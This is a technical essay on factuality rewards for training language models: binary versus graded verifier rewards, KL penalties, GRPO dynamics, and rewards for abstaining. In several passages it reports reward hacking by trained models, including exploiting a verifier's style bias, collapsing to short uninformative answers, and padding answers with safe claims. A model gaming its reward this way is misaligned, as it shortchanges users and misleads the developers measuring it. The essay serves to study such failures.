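As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on passing the check. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every answer that fails produces the same distribution. Dymetman proves that, among all models that always pass, this distribution is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence.

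Without a KL term, the optimum is no longer unique. Any model that gives only passing answers earns the maximum reward, even if it gives the same answer every time. The KL penalty is therefore what preserves the starting model's variety among passing answers, and the binary reward helps only by scoring them all equally. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run without the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward climbs while the divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates.

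Binary RAR also passes false answers that the documents do not contradict, and training boosts those as much as true ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines enforcing preservation directly, by penalizing the model for changing the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers. If the verifier accepted one of them by mistake, the penalty protects the false answer along with the true one.

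### Same ratios, fewer detailed answers

Suppose a model answers a biography prompt in one of four ways. Most of its detailed answers contain an error, and most of its short ones do not. With β at 0.1, the two rewards have these optima:

| Kind of answer | Starting share | Precision | Optimal share, binary reward | Optimal share, precision reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no error | 10% | 1 | 33.3% | 19.2% |
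| Short, no error | 20% | 1 | 66.7% | 38.4% |
| Detailed, with an error | 60% | 0.9 | under 0.01% | 42.3% |
| Short, with an error | 10% | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

The binary reward preserves the distribution of clean answers exactly, as the formula requires, so the ratio of detailed to short clean answers stays at 1:2. But the share of detailed answers among all answers falls from 70% to 33%, because the model usually makes mistakes in detailed answers and filtering removes the ones with mistakes. A user would notice that the answers had become shorter.

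The formula gives a short error-free answer the same reward as a detailed one, and in this example the model has twice as many of the short ones to choose from. It therefore does not support the statement by Tong Chen et al., in their summary for general readers, that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Their own experiments with a weaker KL penalty also produced overly short answers.

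Under the precision reward, about 61% of answers are still detailed, but about 42% of all answers contain an error. Precision keeps more detail in this example because it barely penalizes a detailed answer for one mistake. With β at 0.1, the mistake lowers the precision reward by 0.1, which cuts the answer's odds against an error-free one by a factor of 2.7. It lowers the binary reward by 1, which cuts those odds by a factor of about 22,000. If β were 0.01, precision would penalize the mistake as heavily as the binary reward does at 0.1, and detailed answers would also fall to 33%. Comparing the two rewards at the same β therefore partly compares strong training with weak training.

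The precision column also keeps the 1:2 ratio between the clean answers. If the verifier makes no mistakes and the evidence is complete, every clean answer has a precision of 1, so the formula multiplies them all by the same factor. In an appendix, Dymetman shows that for any bounded reward whose maximum some answer attains, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on getting the top score as β approaches zero. With a perfect verifier, the same answers get the top score under precision and under a binary reward, so the two rewards have the same limit.

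### Why clean answers can get different scores

If Binary RAR preserves clean answers better than a precision reward does, the reason must be that precision scores some clean answers higher than others. The most obvious cause is missing evidence. Suppose a detailed clean answer makes ten true claims, of which the documents confirm eight and do not mention two. A short clean answer makes two claims, and the documents confirm both. Their measured precisions are 0.8 and 1. If the detailed answer starts out half as likely as the short one, the precision reward with β at 0.1 makes it about one-fifteenth as likely. Binary RAR gives both answers a 1, so the detailed answer stays half as likely as the short one.

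This advantage comes from checking for contradictions instead of support. A binary reward that required full support would give the detailed answer a 0 and almost eliminate it. A graded reward for the share of claims that the documents do not contradict would give both answers a 1, as Binary RAR does.

Mistakes by the verifier can also give different rewards to answers that contain no errors. Tong Chen et al. tested a version of their reward in which the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserve ratings of 8 to 10 for answers it is very confident contain no errors, so two error-free answers can receive different ratings. If the ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the gap between an 8 and a 10 changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about seven. In training, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain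 styles.

Verifier mistakes can also hurt a binary reward, sometimes more than a graded one. Suppose the verifier has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to any true claim. An answer with 20 claims, all true, then passes 67% of the time, and one with five passes 90% of the time. With β at 0.1, this difference in average reward shifts the ratio toward the shorter answer by a factor of about 11. Under precision, both answers average 0.98 with the same mistakes, so the ratio doesn't change. Binary RAR's verifier reads the whole answer at once, so its mistakes may not accumulate claim by claim as this calculation assumes.

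Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a simpler use of an imperfect reward, in which a model samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. When N is large, the winner may have a high score because the reward model misjudged it. But they prove that, with a well-chosen N, the method achieves the best attainable win rate against the starting model's answers, even when the scores are graded. The proof covers only selection, not training, but it suggests that errors in a graded reward do more harm when the pressure to maximize it is stronger, as in training with a low β.

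Extra terms in the reward change the ratios by design. For example, Xilun Chen et al. use a precision term with an extra 1 in the denominator, which gives a clean answer with 20 supported claims a score of 0.95 and one with five a score of 0.83. Their detail term, with a weight of 0.1, widens the gap by another 0.13. With β at 0.1, the two terms together would move the ratio between the detailed and the short answer from 1:2 to nearly 6:1. Preserving the original ratio is desirable only if the starting model's clean answers were good.

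### What happens to flawed answers

The two rewards also treat answers with errors differently. A binary reward gives them all a 0, so the optimum keeps their relative frequencies. Precision ranks them by the share of their claims that are correct, which favours padding. If ten safe generalities are added to a ten-claim answer with one error, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the padded answer's probability relative to the unpadded one by about 1.6. This matters most for a model that rarely writes a long answer without errors, since most of its long answers are affected.

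An experiment by Tong Chen et al. fits this explanation. They rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, which applies Binary RAR's criterion claim by claim. The model learned to produce true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Missing evidence cannot explain the difference from Binary RAR, because neither reward penalizes a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict.

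Another of their experiments counts against the idea that two-valued rewards protect answer quality in general. They converted VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5, which satisfied the conditions of the preservation result. At the optimum, all answers above the threshold therefore keep their relative frequencies. The trained model still lost utility, which they attribute to the reward's continuing sensitivity to style. Preserving the relative frequencies of passing answers does not ensure that those answers are the useful ones.

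### Learning from groups of eight

The formula describes the end of an ideal training run. In practice, GRPO estimates which answers to favour from a few rollouts at a time, and this affects the two rewards differently.

If a model gives a clean answer to a prompt 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, so only about 34% of groups carry a signal under a binary reward. At a clean rate of 1%, about 8% do. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that groups in which every rollout is correct also carry no signal. A precision reward leaves far fewer groups without one.

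The groups that do carry a signal are unrepresentative. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the bias caused by learning only from groups with both successes and failures. For the prompt with a 5% clean rate, an average of 15% of the rollouts in such groups are clean, so the group mean makes the prompt look three times as easy as it is.

Sparse signals could help preserve a model's behaviour simply because they often leave it with nothing to learn from. On prompts about obscure people, clean rollouts are rare, so Binary RAR often provides no learning signal and only the KL penalty affects the update. When a clean rollout appears, it gets a large advantage, and on such prompts it may well be short or evasive.

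Graded rewards have the opposite problem, because the division by the standard deviation enlarges even trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an exact case. If seven of eight rollouts have the same reward and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the gap is. Those are the same advantages as for one full success among seven failures. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.)

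With a binary reward and eight rollouts, the standard deviation of a mixed group always lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it never changes the scale by much. With a graded reward, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that the minimum noise in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within a group.

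*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect with rewards from a learned model of human preferences. Removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the answers more varied. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. This could matter when comparing Binary RAR with VeriScore, because Tong Chen et al.'s GRPO formula includes the division, while Xilun Chen et al. left it out when they trained on a graded reward.

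A binary reward offers no protection against verifier mistakes in groups whose answers should all get the same reward. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of clean answers, about 34% of groups made up entirely of clean answers will contain a false failure, and the wrongly failed rollout will receive a large negative advantage.

### GRPO has a different optimum

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the optimum. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards, and that GRPO's optimum is not an exponential tilt. The exact formula depends on how the algorithm computes the penalty. For a KL penalty taken in the opposite direction, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimal share of an answer as

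β × a(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Differentiating the KL estimate from *DeepSeekMath* on freshly sampled answers leads to the same form, with β multiplied by the standard deviation. Answers with equal rewards still gain equal factors, so the preservation result survives.

Under GRPO, however, the contrast between the two rewards largely disappears. In the four-answer example, with β at 0.1 and groups large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately, about 0.5% of answers contain an error at GRPO's optimum under the binary reward and about 0.7% under precision. Detailed answers make up about 34% of the total in both cases. As errors become rare, the spread of precision scores shrinks, and dividing by the standard deviation compensates for the small gaps between scores.

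Another feature of GRPO makes it treat clean answers unequally. In the version that Tong Chen et al. describe, the objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so two clean answers with the same advantage have the same total weight, but each token in the shorter one has more weight. This pushes the model more strongly toward short clean answers and less strongly away from each token of a long flawed answer. The exponential-tilting formula leaves out this effect.

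### From one prompt to the whole model

The trained models are far from the formula's optimum. With the very small β that Tong Chen et al. used, the formula predicts almost no contradicted answers, but 37.5% of Qwen3-8B's claims on their long-answer benchmarks were still wrong after training with Binary RAR, compared with 40.6% after training with VeriScore. The benchmarks use different prompts and a stricter check than the training, which accounts for part of the gap between the prediction and the results. Verifier mistakes may also contribute, since *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training with a noisy verifier and a KL penalty settles at an intermediate error rate. The runs were also short, and Tong Chen et al. stopped training if any utility benchmark fell by more than 10%, which directly protects the utility scores whichever reward is used.

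The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer independently. Dymetman gives a toy example in which it can't. An answer is a sequence of three symbols, and it passes if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot reproduce the conditioned base model. Training puts 97% of the probability on three of the nine passing sequences when β is 0.2, and on just one when β is 0.1.

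Other models in the same restricted class come much closer to the conditioned base model, but they pass the check less often, so they score lower on the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward a few outcomes to the average-reward objective. The KL penalty opposes that pressure but does not remove its source. Dymetman saw collapse at low β even with a model that could represent the target, though starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced it. He presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for language models, and a large model is far more flexible than his toy model. If the mechanism applies to factuality training, a low β could make clean answers more uniform even though the theoretical optimum keeps their variety.

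Finally, the result holds separately for each training prompt. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes biographies more cautious can also change how it writes a story or explains a program. The formula does not limit these side effects. Tong Chen et al. write that preserving the distribution of error-free answers "helps preserve the model's capabilities", but the steady arithmetic and programming scores are weak evidence for this, because they hardly changed under the VeriScore reward either.

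## Why two tests of an all-or-nothing reward disagree

Tong Chen et al. trained models with an all-or-nothing factuality reward and found that the models kept their other skills. Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard went from 12.6 to 12.5. Wang and colleagues also used one in their grounding-only runs, but scores on CL-bench and creative writing fell sharply. Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard dropped from 20.8% to 10.8%. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and sampled eight rollouts per prompt, so the model and the basic algorithm cannot explain the difference.

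Most of the other settings differ:

| Setting | Tong Chen et al. | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| What earns a zero | A contradiction with retrieved documents | Any unsupported or contradicted sentence |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 (8B), 0.003 (4B) | None listed |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Prompts per step | 16 | 64 |
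| Training prompts | User requests that call for checkable facts | 2,000 questions about a supplied document and 2,000 user requests |
| Training length | About 2,000 steps, or 1,000 for VeriScore | Not stated |
| Stopping rule | Stop if any utility benchmark drops by more than 10% | None described |
| Rule against very short answers | None described | Fixed penalty |
| Capability tests | Ten tests of chat, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding | CL-bench and creative writing |

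### A stricter pass mark

The second study sets a stricter standard for passing than Binary RAR does, especially on prompts with a document. On those prompts, the judge must mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt backs it, so a response that adds a true fact from memory scores zero.

A stricter rule forces a model to change more. If the starting model passes with probability A, the closest model that always passes is at a KL distance of −log A. Song and colleagues' figures imply that a ten-claim answer would contain no contradicted claim about 75% of the time and be fully supported about 0.25% of the time. These rates give distances of 0.28 and 6.0, using natural logarithms, so requiring full support would take about 20 times as much change. The real gap is probably smaller because errors cluster. On Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave fully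 grounded answers 21% of the time, a distance of about 1.5.

The training prompts may add to the effect. Both teams took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Tong Chen et al. used GPT-4.1 to keep only requests whose answers contained verifiable facts, and discarded any for which they found fewer than three documents. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter. People ask chatbots for stories, so training on unfiltered prompts could apply a grounding reward to fiction. The judge has a separate label for sentences that need no factual support, but if it sometimes mislabeled these, the model would learn to write less. This might explain part of the loss in creative writing, though neither team tested it.

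Wang and colleagues took the other half of their prompts from the pool they built for their 2025 study. To build it, they selected web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and had a language model write questions about them, such as requests for a summary or a comparison. Half of the training therefore rewarded staying close to a long document, which Tong Chen et al. did not train their models to do.

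### The missing KL coefficient

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues list their learning rate, batch size and sampling temperature, but no KL coefficient. Their reward formulas contain no KL term, and they don't link to training code. In their December 2025 paper, they removed the KL penalty from GRPO and added dynamic sampling, which typically replaces groups of rollouts that all earned the same reward. The 2026 study also uses dynamic sampling and probably had no KL penalty either, but the published details don't confirm this.

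Omitting the penalty would be ordinary practice. According to the RLHF Book lecture on regularization, recent training recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi models dropped it. In a recipe for training computer-terminal agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers set β to 0. The lecture also argues that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models. That argument is weaker for a factuality reward, because the reward relies on a language model's judgment and a nearly empty answer can satisfy it.

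Dynamic sampling could make the missing KL penalty matter more. It removes the groups in which only that penalty acts. If β is also 0, every group in the batch pushes the model toward a higher reward, and no penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

### What happened when the penalty was too weak

Tong Chen et al. tested Binary RAR with different values of the penalty β. With β at 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its hallucination rate and AlpacaEval win rate both fell. Its answers stayed informative and its chat quality was maintained when β was 0.003.

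The paper does not name the model used in this ablation. It was most likely Qwen3-4B, which was trained at 0.003 for the main results. Qwen3-8B was trained at 0.001, and its AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. If the ablation had used the 8B model, its result at 0.001 would conflict with the main result for that model.

The 8B model's answers got shorter with a β of 0.001, mostly because they contained fewer incorrect claims. Training cut the number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The same β therefore seems to have made the 8B model usefully concise while leading the other model to hack its reward.

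The formula for the theoretical optimum gives almost the same result at either value of β, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. For example, a stronger penalty may counteract GRPO's tendency to favour short, clean answers.

If Wang and colleagues did train without a penalty, their Qwen3-4B run was even less constrained than the one that failed in Tong Chen et al.'s ablation. It also produced answers with fewer claims. The two studies' results would then be consistent about what an all-or-nothing reward does under a weak penalty, and their headline results would differ because Tong Chen et al. chose a stronger penalty for this model.

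The higher learning rate is a less convincing explanation. With the usual Adam-type optimizers, a weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. Wang and colleagues report that their Qwen runs had clearly separated within about 100 steps, when a weight could have moved by about 0.0003. Over 2,000 steps at the lower rate, it could move by 0.002. Larger steps may still make training less stable, but the higher rate does not by itself mean that the model's weights moved further.

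### Stopping on the reported benchmarks

Tong Chen et al.'s 10% stopping rule makes sense for a developer who wants a usable model, but it makes it harder to claim that the reward preserves skills, because the rule and the claim rely on the same benchmarks. A run that damages one of the ten skills ends early, so the published drop in that skill is smaller than it would have been after full training.

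Wang and colleagues describe no equivalent safeguard. During training they monitored small samples from their four factual benchmarks, which did not include CL-bench or creative writing. Qwen3-4B's relative losses on both far exceeded 10%. Tong Chen et al.'s rule would have ended the run before the losses grew that large if their list had included those tests.

The rule probably did not directly produce Binary RAR's good results. Those runs appear to have lasted the usual 2,000 steps, and the largest relative drop on any of the ten benchmarks was about 4%, on Arena-Hard with the 8B model.

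Tong Chen et al. also seem to have applied the 10% limit loosely. Their published VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, or 23% of its original score, which exceeds the limit whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the score. Qwen3-4B trained on a judge's ratings lost 11.8 points on IFEval, or 14%, yet they name VeriScore as the only exception to the usual 2,000 steps. They may have checked the benchmarks only occasionally, or published the saved version of the model that exceeded the limit instead of the one before it.

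Stopping VeriScore training at 1,000 steps probably understates both the harm to chat quality and the improvement in factuality, because the model trained for only half as long. Even so, its hallucination rate on long answers was only about three points above that of the Binary RAR model. A fairer comparison would evaluate both models at several points in training and compare their skills at the same hallucination rate.

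The ablation judged each value of β partly by AlpacaEval, one of the reported benchmarks, and the 4B model's main results use the value that did better. The model's steady AlpacaEval score shows that a developer can find a setting that avoids the loss, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a setting chosen in advance.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints can create a small apparent gain even when nothing has improved. Suppose each of ten benchmarks has a random error of two points. Their average then has an error of about 0.6 points, and the best of five equally good checkpoints would score about 0.7 points above the true average if their errors were independent. Tong Chen et al. report that the 8B model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2. They describe a stopping rule and no search for the best checkpoint, so this calculation does not estimate their bias, but it does show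 that a gain of 0.6 points is too small to establish an improvement. A loss like the one in creative writing would still be visible despite random error of this size.

The cleanest remedy is to stop training on one set of tests and report another.

### Different skills, different tests

In the abstract of the 2026 version of their Binary RAR paper, Tong Chen et al. claim that the binary reward preserves instruction following, mathematics and coding better than graded factuality rewards do. Wang and colleagues measured none of these skills. Tong Chen et al. did not measure how much required information an answer covers, or report a separate result for creative writing. Each team could therefore be right about the skills it tested.

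The closest overlap between the two tests is Arena-Hard, but the scoring differs. Tong Chen et al. report a style-adjusted score, while Wang and colleagues report a win rate against a fixed baseline and describe no correction for length. If a model's answers become shorter, its score may drop more without such a correction.

However, length correction does not seem to be hiding a loss in the 8B model. Its uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate was 59.4% before training with Binary RAR and 59.3% after, even though its answers became shorter. Tong Chen et al. give no uncorrected win rate for the 4B model, which is the one both teams trained.

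### What research on forgetting predicts

Studies of forgetting help explain why skills in mathematics and coding may survive even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the others. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers, reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

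Shenfeld and colleagues then found that, of the measurements they tried, the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task best predicted how much a model forgets. They studied this most closely in a small image classifier, which they trained to tell odd digits from even ones and then tested on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the classifier.

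Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the classifier by supervised learning on labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting model. The classifier forgot less this way than under reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only through its tendency to find solutions close to the starting model. They attribute that tendency to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated.

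Howard Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree about on-policy training but question the link to KL divergence. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge questions or arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average drop in performance on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. For the two largest models, GRPO lowered average performance by at most 3.4 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers lowered it by 5.6 to 38.5 points.

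Howard Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at 0. The two settings gave similar improvements and losses, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. In the 2026 conference version, they add that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting proposed in *RL's Razor* does not always hold in their experiments. A strong relationship in one set of models therefore does not show that it holds generally.

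The KL penalty could still explain the disagreement, even though models in both studies kept their skills without one. The rewards in those studies required a correct answer or a completed task, so an empty response received no reward. An all-or-nothing factuality reward can give full marks to a response with almost no content, so the penalty may be essential in factuality training even though it makes little difference in arithmetic training.

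The forgetting studies also measure something different, since a model can become terse and still know how to write a program or answer a multiple-choice question. Staying close to the starting model does not guarantee complete answers either, because the closest model that always passes may give mostly short ones. The forgetting results fit Tong Chen et al.'s steady scores in mathematics and coding, but they are weak evidence about whether a model will still write a good story or cover every point on a checklist. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how their findings extend to more varied kinds of writing.

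Both factuality studies use on-policy training, so that cannot explain why their results disagree. Neither team reports the KL divergence of its trained models from their starting points, which would show whether the models in the second study moved further.

Training without a KL penalty may have damaged reasoning in one case. In the December 2025 study, Wang and colleagues tested their models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. When they rewarded only the final answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% on the 2024 problems and from 50.0% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. When they also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, accuracy stayed at 62.5% on the 2024 problems and fell to 47.5% on the 2025 problems. Another model, MiMo-7B, improved greatly on both sets.

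Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data was of lower quality than Qwen's original data and caused some forgetting. The training included mathematics problems, some deliberately unanswerable, so the drop may have little to do with factuality rewards. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a seven-point drop is about two problems.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The weaker KL penalty is the best-supported explanation, because Tong Chen et al. changed β and saw the answers collapse. But it still relies on an inference that Wang and colleagues used little or no penalty. The stricter pass mark is also a plausible explanation, but neither team compared the two rules with everything else held the same. The difference in tests could account for much of the disagreement even if both rewards had identical effects.

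As a first check, the teams could exchange models and run each other's tests, which would require no new training. If the Binary RAR version of Qwen3-4B also did badly on CL-bench and creative writing, the original benchmarks would have missed a real loss. If it did well, the disagreement would come from how the models were trained.

To find that cause, researchers could train Qwen3-4B four times, once for each combination of pass mark (no contradicted claims, or no unsupported sentences) and β (0 or 0.003). All four runs would use the same prompts, learning rate, sampling method and number of steps, with no stopping rule and no special penalty for short answers. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure hallucination rate, number of correct claims, KL divergence from the starting model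 and performance on both teams' tests.

If the penalty is responsible, both runs with β = 0 should lose chat quality and coverage, while both runs with β = 0.003 should keep them. If the stricter pass mark is responsible, the stricter run should do worse than the other at both values of β. If only the strict run without a penalty fails, the loss requires both factors, and Wang and colleagues' result would be evidence against that combination rather than against all-or-nothing rewards in general.

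## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Most of the losses described so far came from long answers that lost content. Short factual answers have little to trim, so the concern is that training makes a model abstain on questions it could have answered correctly, such as what year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. The size of that risk depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

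### The confidence above which answering pays

Suppose a reward gives c for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and a for an abstention, and the model's answer has probability p of being correct. Answering earns p × c + (1 − p) × w on average. That is more than a when

p > (a − w) / (c − w).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. A model maximizes its average reward by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

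The threshold varies widely between published rewards. The usual reward for correctness gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2, 1 and −1 for the same three outcomes. Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1, 0.1 and 0 for short questions, with −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer.

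| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Amatya and colleagues derive the same two-thirds figure for KnowRL's correctness term. KnowRL also adds the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning to the reward, which can move the threshold. If evidence supports half of the facts in an attempt's reasoning and a refusal's reasoning contains no facts, the threshold drops to 0.5.

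The same threshold applies in GRPO. An abstention has a positive advantage when it earns more than the group's average, which happens exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the threshold. For example, if eight rollouts under the TruthRL reward contain one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The right answer then gets an advantage of +2.12, each abstention +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. Wei and colleagues describe any group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention. By this arithmetic, such a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

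The abstention reward also has no direct effect on a group in which no rollout abstains, so a model that never says "I don't know" at the start of training may not learn to.

### Rewarding only correctness

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so developers who tune models to do well on them favour guessing. This scoring sets the threshold at 0, which means that even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test give a confidence target t, award 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deduct t/(1 − t) for an error. With a target of 0.75, an error loses three points. These values make the threshold exactly t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of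 being right is above t.

Training on correctness alone can also make a model less cautious than it was before. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that such training can cut refusal rates by more than 80% on mathematics problems that lack the information needed for an answer. Making such problems 10% of the training data reversed much of the drop, with what the paper describes as a minimal loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

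Wang and colleagues used the same kind of unanswerable problem for a quarter of their mathematics training questions. Qwen3-4B recognized only 5.5% of the unanswerable problems in the test set before training and 74% to 78% afterwards. It is hard to tell from their mixed AIME results how these problems affected accuracy, because the training changed much else.

### Separating abstentions from errors

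Wei and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of a reward that ignores abstention with one that recognizes it. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents in the prompt. The binary version gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. These are the averages over the four sets, where abstentions are what remains after right and wrong answers:

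| Model and reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, from memory**, untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Correct or not | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, with documents**, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Correct or not | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, from memory**, untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
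| Correct or not | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, with documents**, untrained | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Correct or not | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in all four settings, as expected with a threshold of 0. It produced the highest number of right answers, but when the models answered from memory, they also gave more wrong answers than before training.

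Models trained with the ternary reward answered correctly 6 to 10 points less often than those trained with the binary reward, and wrongly 29 to 58 points less often. If both models could have answered the same questions correctly, about 12% to 22% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer, well below the 50% at which abstaining stops being worthwhile. Compared with the untrained model, the largest drop in correct answers was 4.1 points, for Qwen answering from memory, while Llama with documents gained 6.7 points.

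Wei and colleagues don't report how accurate the models are when forced to answer every question, so the gap between the two trained versions has two possible explanations. The ternary model may be able to give the missing answers but abstain instead, or training on correctness may have taught the binary model to find more of them, particularly in documents.

On GSM8K, which tests whether the caution spreads to arithmetic, the ternary model got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training, and abstained on 2.7%. R-Tuning, a supervised method, teaches a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions that the model got wrong in all 256 sampled attempts. The model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the arithmetic problems. When Qwen answered factual questions from memory, R-Tuning had a similar error rate to the ternary reward (11.3% against 12.9%) but produced about half as many right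 answers (9.8% against 18.6%).

The paper's main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This equals the average ternary reward multiplied by 100, so only the ternary model was trained on the rule used to score both models. The separate rates in the table avoid this problem.

### Changing the price of an abstention

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents, and include the binary reward, which gives an abstention −1.

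| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The formula predicts which answers each step should remove. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 should remove answers with up to a 25% chance of being right, and 17% of the answers withheld at that step were right (2.6 points out of 15.2). The next step should remove answers with a 25% to 50% chance, but only 13% of those withheld were right. The last step should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance, and 63% were right. These figures are rough because each row comes from a separately trained model, but they suggest that the models could estimate their chances of being right well enough to be useful.

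Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. That holds for their measure, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A medical service and a quiz app could reasonably choose different thresholds for abstaining.

Finer rewards did not improve on the ternary reward. In one variant, the team sampled 256 answers per question to find the questions the model could not answer, and gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those. With the binary reward, this cut Llama's average error rate from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding it to the ternary reward left the error rate at about 19% and lowered truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels marking which questions the model cannot answer go out of date as the model learns.

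Three other variants added a score for the quality of the model's reasoning. The best of them scored 37.0 for truthfulness on CRAG, compared with 37.2 for the plain ternary reward. Adding the reasoning score directly raised judged reasoning quality from 56.6% to 59.1%, but truthfulness fell to 36.1.

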